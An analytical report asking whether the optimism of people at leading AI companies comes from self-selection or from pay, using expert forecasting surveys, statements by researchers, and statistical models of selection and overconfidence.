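# Why AI builders are optimistic: self-selection or the influence of pay

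## What are the two explanations of AI builders' optimism?

In this report, "builders" are the founders and employees of the few companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Critics often accuse builders of expecting too much from AI and fearing it too little. This accusation matters because many researchers, including some builders, think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction.

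There are two competing explanations for this optimism. The first is selection. Optimists seek out the work, companies prefer to hire them, and people with doubts stay away or leave. The second is pay. Builders earn high salaries and usually receive equity, which is shares in the company that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. According to this explanation, people join with ordinary views and then sincerely come to believe what suits their financial interests. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, the habit of weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants to be true.

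People close to the industry have raised both explanations. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that the people who understood the danger did not start AI companies, and that those who did start them had found some way to convince themselves that all would be well. This is mostly a claim about selection, though a founder who talks himself into confidence while standing to make a fortune is partly an example of the influence of pay. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worried about pay in his own case. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* (2025), which he wrote after leaving the grant-making foundation and before starting at the AI company, he listed reliance on a large salary and ownership of equity among the things that might distort his views.

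### One gap, several histories

The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both can produce the same survey results. In a hypothetical survey, builders put the probability that AI causes a catastrophe at 5% on average, while outsiders of similar age and technical training put it at 15%. The builders may have already said 5% before they joined, or they may have started at 15% and come down to 5% on the job.

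Write *B* for what builders believe now, *O* for what outsiders believe now, and *B*₀ for what the same builders would believe now had they never joined. Then

*B* − *O* = (*B* − *B*₀) + (*B*₀ − *O*)

The left side is the observed gap, here 5 − 15 = −10 percentage points. The first bracket on the right is the effect of the job and the second is selection. Nobody can observe *B*₀ directly, and a single survey supplies only *B* and *O*, so any value of *B*₀ fits the data:

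| Possible history | *B* | *B*₀ | *O* | Effect of the job | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists joined | 5% | 5% | 15% | 0 | −10 |
| The job changed minds | 5% | 15% | 15% | −10 | 0 |
| Some of each | 5% | 10% | 15% | −5 | −5 |
| Worried people joined, then relaxed | 5% | 20% | 15% | −15 | +5 |

Statisticians use the same identity for medical treatments and training schemes. They call the first bracket the average treatment effect on the treated and the second selection bias. The lecture slides *Observational Studies* describe a simple difference in means as a combination of two unknown quantities.

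The case in the last row of the table could arise because some people join AI companies out of fear of the technology, hoping to make it safer. Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thought he was substantially more worried about AI systems escaping human control than the typical person there. If enough recruits resemble him, selection makes the company's staff more pessimistic on average, and the job could have a large effect on their views even if the gap between builders and outsiders is small.

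*B*₀ can differ a good deal from what builders believed on the day they joined, because later events might have changed their beliefs even if they had stayed out. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a prominent academic AI researcher, writes that he long supposed human-level AI was decades to centuries away. After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, he changed his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He had not taken a job at an AI company in between. If he had, comparing his views before and after would have made the change look like the employer's influence, when public events produced it. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs a second group of similar people who stayed out, to show how far beliefs moved anyway.

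The choice of outsiders matters as much, since selection shapes them too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at an event on AI risk at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was in the 40–60% band. AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Part of the difference may come from the wording and the two years between the surveys, but people who give up an evening to hear about AI risk are plainly not a random sample, and almost any profession would look complacent compared with them.

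Outsiders' views are also shaped by where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Several described academia as a place that rewards scepticism, and one said that a researcher who raises the more dramatic scenarios there risks being derided as a crackpot. So *B*₀ depends on what the builder would have done instead. The same person might have become a doubting professor or a hopeful founder of another start-up, and the effect of the job is always relative to one of these alternatives.

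### Pay is only part of the job

Even a perfect measurement of *B* − *B*₀ would not isolate the effect of pay, because the salary comes with new colleagues, inside knowledge and a position that friends admire. Carlsmith treated the company's possible role as an echo chamber and the financial incentives as separate influences.

Readers of his essay disagreed about which is stronger. One Anthropic employee with equity wrote that his social surroundings, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know all put pressure on his thinking, and that the value of his shares accounted for a tiny fraction of it. Another commenter objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing the influence of money proves little. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the social pressures, and people cannot tell by introspection how much each contributes.

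Bengio's account shows how strongly parts of a job other than pay can affect how researchers feel about their work. By 2019 he had read the arguments about loss of control over AI and understood them intellectually, yet he went on feeling good about his research and, as he puts it, looking the other way. He explains this by career, identity and the wish to see oneself as a good person, not by salary or shares. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* he lists the commercial interests of industry and the psychological difficulty for researchers as separate influences on the debate.

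Pay can also change what people do without changing what they believe. The essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* starts from the familiar point that a salary gets people to do things they would rather not do. An engineer may think the risk is 15%, take the money, and still think it is 15%, so a survey of beliefs would not detect the effect of pay. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a person, who expects disaster whether or not he takes part and sees no reason to give up the income, though they doubt that this describes most builders.

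### Optimism about what?

"Optimism" covers at least three beliefs, and a person can hold any one of them without the others. Optimism about capabilities is the belief that AI will advance fast and succeed commercially. Optimism about safety is the belief that catastrophe is unlikely or will probably be prevented. Optimism about one's own company is the belief that it will act more safely, or succeed more often, than its rivals.

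AI builders' reputation for optimism is best supported on capabilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected expert forecasts, most of which fall far short of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. Builders are less clearly optimistic about safety. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as putting the chance of something going wrong on the scale of human civilisation at between 10 and 25 percent. They regard this as far too low, but Amodei is not denying the danger. The writer Jasmine Sun has held long off-the-record interviews with researchers at the leading companies. Qureshi, who summarised a conversation with her for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that these researchers acknowledge the risks and build AI anyway.

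In his essay, Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing a part in human extinction, but that the world was probably better off with it, partly because he trusted its attitude to safety more than some competitors'. He formed this view before Anthropic started paying him. Self-selection can therefore make employees loyal to a particular company from their first day.

The pay explanation applies differently to optimism about capabilities and optimism about safety because the stakes differ. A person's stake in a belief is what they gain financially if it turns out true, or if others act as though it is. Someone with equity gains if AI advances quickly and sells well, so if they are optimistic about capabilities, they also expect to become richer. They gain from optimism about safety if colleagues and regulators share it, because the company can then release its next system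 without delay. Conversely, Carlsmith notes that employees with equity who decide in favour of safety stand to lose money, potentially a lot of it.

### When is optimism an error?

Nothing so far implies that builders are wrong. In the invented case, the evidence might support 5%, which would make the outsiders too gloomy, or 15%, or 30%, which would make both groups too hopeful. Anyone who calls builders overconfident needs a standard other than the outsiders' opinion and needs to say which kind of overconfidence they mean. The psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy distinguished three kinds in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), and their division has become standard. Overestimation is thinking too highly of one's own performance or chance of success, as when a student believes he got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is exaggerating one's standing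 relative to others. Overprecision is being too certain. When researchers ask people for ranges that should contain the right answer 90% of the time, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

For overplacement they give a formula that corrects for real differences:

overplacement = (*E*[*X*ᵢ] − *E*[*X*ⱼ]) − (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)

where *E*[*X*ᵢ] and *E*[*X*ⱼ] are the scores a person expects for herself and for someone else, and *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the actual scores. Suppose an employee expects her company to score 80 in a safety audit and a rival to score 60, and the auditors award 70 and 65. She has overestimated her company by 10 points and overplaced it by 20 − 5 = 15. Her company really was the better one, and she still overplaced it.

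These errors need not occur together. Moore and Healy gave 82 participants a series of ten-question quizzes. On the hard quizzes, people scored 0.71 on average but believed they had scored 1.50. On the easy ones, they scored 8.86 and believed they had scored 8.64. Moore and Healy's theory explains this pattern without assuming any wishful thinking. Someone who expected to get five right, but vaguely senses after a hard quiz that she got one, guesses a number in between. She knows even less about how others did, so her guess for them stays closer to five, and she ranks herself below them. Hard tasks therefore tend to make people overestimate their own scores while ranking themselves too low relative to others.

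If making advanced AI safe is harder than people expected, the same reasoning would lead builders to overestimate their chances even if they had no money at stake. But it would not lead them to think their own company is safer than the rest. If staff at several rival companies each believe that theirs is the safest, most of them must be mistaken, and selection or the influence of the job becomes a more natural explanation. Overprecision is separate from both of these errors, and pessimists can show it too, as Dawson and colleagues note in a study of the self-employed.

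### Better knowledge and insincere speech

Builders may also be more optimistic than other people because they know more. One researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies have watched several years of rapid progress and seen the arguments against it fail one after another. When the gap in optimism is divided between selection and the effect of the job, knowledge that people brought with them counts towards selection, and knowledge they gained at work counts towards the effect of the job. Either part can therefore reflect good reasons as well as bias, and measuring its size does not show which. Inside knowledge bears directly on how fast the next system will improve, but much less on whether humanity could control a system far more capable than any that exists.

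Alternatively, builders may not believe what they say. Sceptics in the same interviews pointed out that AI companies answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. Employees may also keep quiet about danger. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated what he could publish without the company's approval. He treated limits on what he could say as a separate problem from the risk that his opinions would change. Some builders may instead have overstated the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some executives who spoke of the end of the world around 2015 never really expected it, and said it because it sounded visionary and attracted funding. Since researchers record only what people say, the decomposition strictly needs another term, which is the figure builders state minus the figure they believe. If builders privately believe 15% and say 5%, that term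 accounts for the whole gap.

### How researchers can separate the explanations

Three research designs get around the missing *B*₀. Researchers can measure beliefs before entry by questioning a large group of people every year, then comparing those who later take up an occupation with those who never do. Dawson, de Meza and colleagues (2014), in *Entrepreneurship*, did this for self-employment in Britain. Researchers can also assign stakes at random, giving some participants money that depends on one answer being true. Because chance alone decides who has the stake, the selection term drops out on average, as the textbook chapter *Selection Problem* shows. Finally, they can compare applicants just above and just below an admission cutoff, who should have held nearly the same beliefs when they applied and differ mainly in whether they got the place.

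## Are people who build AI more optimistic than other informed people?

We need to establish that builders are more optimistic than outsiders before asking how much of the gap comes from selection and how much from the effect of the job. Much of the optimism that critics complain about comes from a few chief executives. Surveys that include the thousands of other people who build AI show much smaller differences between builders and outsiders. Builders may even be more worried than outsiders about the dangers of AI.

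### Capabilities: the executives differ more than their staff

The most detailed forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. For its first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues surveyed 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. They also surveyed 60 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

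The heads of the AI companies expect far more than this panel does. In January 2025, Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things. That August, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a longer estimate of five to ten years. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

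In April and May 2026, the organisers asked the panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. They defined it as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave such agreement an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happens, expected it in 2050.

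The comparison is a little unfair to the executives. The organisers reward panellists for accuracy, whereas chief executives speak in front of investors and recruits, and journalists repeat their boldest remarks. The panel's question also requires a majority of experts to agree, which could take years after the event itself. But these differences probably explain only part of the gap of about two decades between the forecasts.

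If AI builders in general shared the executives' expectations, the panel's industry members should be noticeably more optimistic than its professors. Murphy and colleagues looked for such differences by comparing the four groups of experts with one another on every question where one direction clearly meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is hard to interpret because the same people answered related questions, so one unusual batch of respondents could produce several significant results. Half of the comparisons also don't involve industry, since only three of the six pairs of groups include it. Murphy and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the popular idea that employees of AI companies expect faster progress than other experts.

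However, few of the 76 industry members build the most capable systems. Twenty worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chip designer Nvidia. Another 21 worked for other large developers or heavily funded AI companies, or had contributed to leading models. The rest joined the industry group in other ways, such as through referrals.

With groups this small, only a large difference would show up reliably. For a standard test at the 5% threshold, the smallest gap that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

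2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) standard deviations,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. For 76 industry members and 68 economists, that is 0.47 standard deviations. For the 20 employees of the five leading companies against the 263 experts outside industry, it is 0.65. If the answers follow a bell curve, the typical employee of those companies would have to be more bullish than about three quarters of the other experts before the test became dependable. A moderate difference could easily go unnoticed, and Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons between groups have less statistical power.

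Staff at the top developers were also less likely to take part. They made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave these employees' answers more weight to compensate, and the results barely changed. But reweighting cannot correct the results if the employees who replied think differently from those who didn't.

The Forecasting Research Institute also misreported one of the panel's best-known results at first. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the closest to what had happened. The average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal criticised this reading in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025).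 A predicted share of votes is not a probability, and a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote does not therefore have a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its wording.

The error matters for comparisons between groups as well, because a question about other people's votes can hide disagreement. Suppose a panellist puts the probability of a fast world at *p*, and thinks that a share *a* of the panel would vote "rapid" in such a world and a share *b* would do so otherwise. Her predicted vote is then

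*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If *a* = 70% and *b* = 5%, an enthusiast with *p* = 60% answers 44% and a sceptic with *p* = 10% answers 11.5%. Their answers differ by only 32.5 percentage points, although their values of *p* differ by 50. Builders could therefore be more optimistic than their answers to this question suggest. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a good deal of progress, including AI that could do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, so people who expected stagnation had no option that matched their view. Most of LEAP's other questions are about measurable quantities and avoid both problems.

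A separate survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), points in the same direction as LEAP. It asked economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the future of the American economy. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), who writes about technology and the economy, reports that it ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

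The median AI company employee forecast economic growth of 2.5% a year, as did the median member of each of the other four groups. This is above the 2.0% typical of medium-run forecasts by governments and banks, but far from a technological revolution. The employees also expected only a small fall in the share of adults who work or look for work, about what an ageing population alone would cause. Amodei, by contrast, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within five years. On this evidence, the forecasts of AI company staff seem closer to those of economists than to those of their own chief executives.

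People could make the same growth forecast while holding different views of the technology. An employee might expect brilliant systems that businesses are slow to adopt, while an economist expects mediocre systems that spread quickly. Karger and colleagues therefore also asked about capabilities, and found that all five groups expected substantial advances by 2030 and that people within a group disagreed with one another much more than the groups did. Disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and less from different views of how soon such AI would arrive.

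The industry sample was again tiny, with 27 people from a list of about 2,200 invitations, some of them duplicates. Many of the invitations went to employees of well-funded start-ups, and the definition of an industry professional included people who make tools that apply other companies' models. The sample is therefore weak evidence about the average engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Interviews suggest that builders and academics do differ on the most dramatic possibilities. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and found them divided over whether AI might automate its own development and set off explosive progress. Company researchers took the idea more seriously than academics did. This need not contradict the two surveys, because median forecasts reveal little about extreme outcomes. Two groups can agree on the most likely growth rate while one gives much more weight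 to explosive growth. However, 25 interviews cannot show how common either view is, and academics are a poor neutral standard because they are under pressure to be sceptical.

So far, events have mostly supported the executives' optimism. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a member of the LEAP panel, compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders had expected progress slightly too soon. What they said would happen in six months generally took between six and 18.

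The individual forecasts support his claim. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and by September 2026 the best score was 94%. Late in 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 33% by the end of 2030 on a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that level soon after the survey closed. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

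A good record during a period of rapid progress does not prove good judgement, because someone who badly wanted AI to succeed and always guessed high would also have scored well. Some of the executives' predictions are also not due yet. Todd notes that the large effects on employment and economic growth have not yet appeared, which is what most forecasters expected. But anyone who attributes the executives' confidence in the technology to bias has to explain why forecasters with much less money at stake did worse.

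### Safety: little sign that builders worry less

For years, the standard evidence on researchers' fears was a survey that AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, and it covers the whole field, including researchers at universities, at leading AI companies and at neither. Researchers seem to have become more worried since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

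A team at University College London compared industry with academia in a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% named an existential threat when asked about their worries, and that the proportion was about the same in industry and academia. More mentioned malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). A researcher can believe in a serious risk and still name a more immediate one, so the 3% is not an estimate of how many think extinction is possible. A larger group had concerns about controlling future advanced AI.

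People in the AI industry did differ from others on a question about companies' costs. Tech Brew (2025) reports from the same survey that 25% of them thought companies should be free to train their systems on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics agreed with the public, and were even more likely to say that companies should need the creator's explicit permission. The gap is small, and either selection or pay could explain it, but it suggests that an employer's influence may be easier to find in opinions about particular rules than in opinions about the end of the world.

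The best-known estimate by a builder is far more pessimistic than the typical expert's. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, contrasts Amodei's 25% with the LEAP experts' answers of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. These estimates are for different events. The experts estimated the chance that AI directly causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute describes Amodei's figure as the chance of extinction, though the remark that Yudkowsky and Soares quote could also cover disasters with fewer deaths. Amodei is also only one builder, and people quote him because his figure is startling. Still, it is hard to argue that he plays down the danger compared with other experts.

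Part of the difference probably comes from his expectations about speed. In May and June 2026, the LEAP organisers asked for the probability of the same catastrophe under different rates of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median answers from the experts:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
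| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

People who expect rapid progress should therefore report more danger, even if they are no more worried than anyone else about a given level of AI. Suppose a builder thinks rapid progress is 60% likely, an outsider thinks it is 20% likely, and both accept the table's figures for 2100. Ignoring the moderate scenario, the builder should put the risk at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8%, and the outsider at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6%. A builder who also says 3.6% appears to agree with the outsider but is much more hopeful that fast-moving AI will turn out safe. Surveys that compare overall probabilities would miss this optimism. To find it, researchers would have to ask both groups the conditional questions and publish the answers by employer.

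LEAP's experts were more hopeful than the public about AI's overall effect, but they also thought AI was more likely to cause a disaster. In the spring of 2026, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. Yet the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while the median member of the public gave 35%.

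### What over a thousand signatures show

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026 and signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, is the largest public expression of concern by builders. The signatories write that these companies may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of AI advancing faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that advance. Amodei signed, along with four of his Anthropic co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines.

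If the signatories believe what they signed, they expect AI to become very powerful soon and see losing control of it as a real possibility. The statement is therefore evidence against the idea that AI builders as a group dismiss the danger. It also shows that people at every level, from staff engineers to founders, can be very confident in the technology and still worry about its consequences.

The signatures are much weaker evidence of how worried each person is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could sign, as could someone who puts it at 50%, because both might want the option of slowing down. The statement opens with the hope that AI will help create a dramatically better future, and its signatories ask for tools without committing to use them. In personal comments published alongside it, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" and wants the competitors to coordinate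 to slow it, while John Schulman of Thinking Machines writes only that coordination may be needed.

The signatories also chose whether to sign, so they may not represent employees in general. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 employees could have signed. The 1,171 who did would be about 12% of them, but the share who agree with the text could be anything from 12% to 100%, because people may leave a petition unsigned out of disagreement, caution or lack of time. Several prominent signatories work on AI safety and were presumably more likely to sign than the average engineer. Once the chief executive or chief scientist has signed, an employee also risks little by signing, and may even hope to please them.

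It is unclear whether signing serves the signatories' financial interests. Slower progress could reduce the value of a signatory's shares, which makes signing more convincing than expressing concern with nothing at stake. But the proposed restraint would apply to every company, so each would lose far less than if it stopped alone. A company already in the lead might even welcome it. Some foreign observers suspect the motive is national advantage instead. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* includes China's complaint that the idea is a "Cold War tactic".

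By September 2026, after a leading Anthropic researcher resigned, several chief executives were calling for a slowdown to let regulation catch up. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of Americans held that view, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Nobody put the same question to staff at AI companies, so we cannot say whether they are more or less anxious than the public. But these events do not fit well with the common view that people who build AI are less worried about it than outsiders.

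### Loyalty to one's own company

Pay and selection would both be most likely to produce optimism about one's own company, but the surveys described above do not measure this kind of optimism. They pool employees of rival companies, so any belief that "we are the responsible ones" cancels out or is hidden in the average. *Pacing the Frontier* has the same limitation, because employees of competing companies can all sign a complaint about competition while each believes that the other companies are the problem.

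A simple survey could settle whether such favouritism exists. Researchers would ask staff at five companies to rank all five from safest (1) to least safe (5), and would count each company equally. If nobody favoured their own company, the average rank people gave their own employer would be 3, whichever company is really the safest. An average of 1.5 would show strong favouritism but not its cause, since some employees, like Carlsmith, preferred their company before they joined.

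### How much there is to explain

On capabilities, company leaders are much more optimistic than other experts, though recent progress has borne out much of their confidence. Researchers have not found a similar gap between ordinary employees and other experts, but they have surveyed too few employees to rule out a moderate one. On safety, the available comparisons do not show that builders are more optimistic, and some of the most prominent builders are openly more worried than the median expert. Builders might still be too hopeful about how safely a very fast advance would go. They are plausibly optimistic about their own companies too, but no one has measured this. The optimism that needs explaining is therefore mostly among the people who found and run the companies, who also have the largest shareholdings and the strongest reasons to have chosen this work.

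## How can selection alone fill a company with optimists?

Selection can make the people in a company far more optimistic than their peers, even if nobody reasons badly and pay has no effect on what anyone thinks. It is enough that people disagree and act on their own estimates. The effect is stronger for founders than for employees, which fits the finding that company leaders stand out from other experts more than their staff do.

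### People overestimate what they choose

*Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) explains the effect with a simple economic model. People have different priors, which are their beliefs before they see any evidence. Each person considers several actions, such as working on a particular project, and picks the one she thinks is most likely to succeed.

Suppose projects A and B each have a 50% chance of success. Alice gives A 60% and B 40%, while Ben gives A 40% and B 60%. Their average estimate is right for both projects, and neither is an optimist in general. But Alice chooses to work on A and Ben chooses B, so each works on a project with a 50% chance of success and believes the chance is 60%. Alice is too pessimistic about B, but this has no visible effect because she doesn't work on it. Each thinks the other has chosen badly and is overconfident.

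Santos-Pinto and Sobel (2005) note in *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments* that overoptimism in this model grows with the spread of people's beliefs and with the number of projects they can choose from. A standard statistical result shows how quickly it grows with the number of options. If the options are equally good, and a person's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, she overestimates the best-looking one by an average of 0.56σ with two options, 1.16σ with five and 1.54σ with ten. A talented engineer can choose among many fields and employers, and the future of AI is hard to estimate, so the effect could be large among AI builders.

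Loyalty to one's own company can arise in the same way, because engineers who join whichever company they consider safest will tend to rank it first. Santos-Pinto and Sobel get a similar result from disagreement about what counts as skill. In their model, people improve the skills they think important and then judge everyone by those skills. A driver who cares about parking practises parking, and so rates herself above a driver who has practised merging onto motorways. Similarly, a company whose staff think testing matters most for safety might invest in testing, while a rival invests in security, and the staff of each could sincerely rate their own company higher. The effect is larger when the ability is more ambiguous, as safety is, but people with few resources may still rate themselves below others by their own standard.

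Failure may not correct these beliefs. If Alice was confident in project A, she will blame bad luck more than an outsider would if it fails, and credit her own choice more if it succeeds. Van den Steen derives both tendencies from the same model, which also implies that people overestimate their control over the outcome. In an earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?* (2002), he says that these biases hinder learning.

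Alice's choice and her forecast both follow from her priors, so she has made no logical mistake. But if she treats her estimates as noisy measurements that could be too high or too low, she should expect the best-looking option to be somewhat worse than it looks.

### Do people correct for this?

*Good Choice, Bad Judgment* (Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova, 2018) tested in four studies whether students and managers make this correction. Under motivated reasoning, people overrate an option to justify having chosen it. If selection is responsible, they should already overrate it before they choose.

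Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm* describes two of the experiments. In the first, participants read listing sheets from recent home sales, chose the house they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. Their estimates were significantly too high compared with those of people who priced a single house assigned at random. In the second, participants estimated prices before choosing, and they had already overestimated the houses they went on to choose. The other experiments used job candidates' scores and the amount of money in jars. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science* reports that participants were generally unbiased when they judged options separately but overestimated the most valuable option in a set, even when they had information that directly signalled each option's value.

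The error also grew when the options were close in true value, when their values were more uncertain and when there were more of them. Selection would be expected to produce this pattern statistically, but a wish to feel good about one's decision would not obviously do so. The experiments therefore show that overoptimism can arise without any need to justify a choice. Choosing a house from a list has little in common with choosing a career, though, so we can't infer from them how much of the optimism at AI companies arises this way.

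Optimism that precedes a decision can also come from the process of deciding. In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) asked entrepreneurs to accept or reject an invented business venture. Before deciding, the entrepreneurs read four pieces of information that the researchers had written and pretested to favour neither decision. Once entrepreneurs leaned one way, they tended to read the next item as supporting that side. This raised their confidence, which then distorted how they read the item after that. The cycle left both those who accepted the venture and those who rejected it with unjustified confidence.

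Someone considering an offer from an AI company may go through the same process. She could become more optimistic in the weeks before she signs, while a friend who turns down a similar offer becomes more pessimistic. If researchers first surveyed them both on her first day at work, the two would seem to have always disagreed. To detect selection on earlier beliefs, researchers need to question people before they start considering the job.

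### A worked example of joining

In this example, the evidence supports a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI, and people's estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. The errors are easiest to describe in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is a probability. On this scale, 10% is −2.20 and 5% is −2.94. If the estimates follow a normal distribution around −2.20 with a standard deviation of 1, about two thirds of people put the risk between 4% and 23%.

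Now suppose that people join an AI company only if they judge the risk to be below 5%. The threshold lies 0.75 standard deviations below the centre, so the share who join is

Φ(−0.75) ≈ 23%,

where Φ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given point. The average estimate among those who join is

−2.20 − φ(0.75)/Φ(−0.75) ≈ −3.52,

where φ is the height of the normal curve. Converted back to a probability, this is 2.9%. The same calculation gives 14% for those who stay out. A survey would find that outsiders put the risk almost five times as high as builders do, although the job has not changed anyone's mind. The threshold itself could depend on pay, since a higher salary might persuade more worried people to join.

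The example assumes that people in general are right on average. If the evidence supported 3%, selection would produce the same gap, but the builders would be almost exactly right.

### Founders and the unilateralist's curse

Founders can be much further from the average than employees, because a new company needs only a few people willing to start it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, studied situations in which any one of several people can go ahead with a project that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and their estimates have no overall bias. If each person has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful project to be worthwhile, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is

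*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If the project's true value is −1, and people's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the value is positive and going ahead. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction has probably overestimated what the item is worth, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

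In the same example, suppose that 100 people could each start an AI company but only the least worried one does. The lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, so the founder's estimate in log-odds is about −2.20 − 2.51 = −4.71, or a risk of 0.9%. This is less than a tenth of the warranted figure and less than a third of the average employee's estimate.

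The founder's estimate depends on how many people could have started the company. It also depends on whether people make the same errors and whether they allow for the effect. The table gives the average estimate of the least worried person, calculated in log-odds:

| Potential founders | Independent errors | Half the variance shared | Everyone moves halfway to the group average |
|---|---|---|---|
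| 10 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

Errors are probably correlated, because potential founders read the same papers and talk to one another. As the third column shows, this brings the founder's estimate closer to everyone else's, but it does not make the group more accurate. If everyone made the same error, they would all join or all stay out, and whenever they joined, all of them would have underestimated the risk. A survey that compares builders with outsiders may therefore not reveal a mistake that both groups share.

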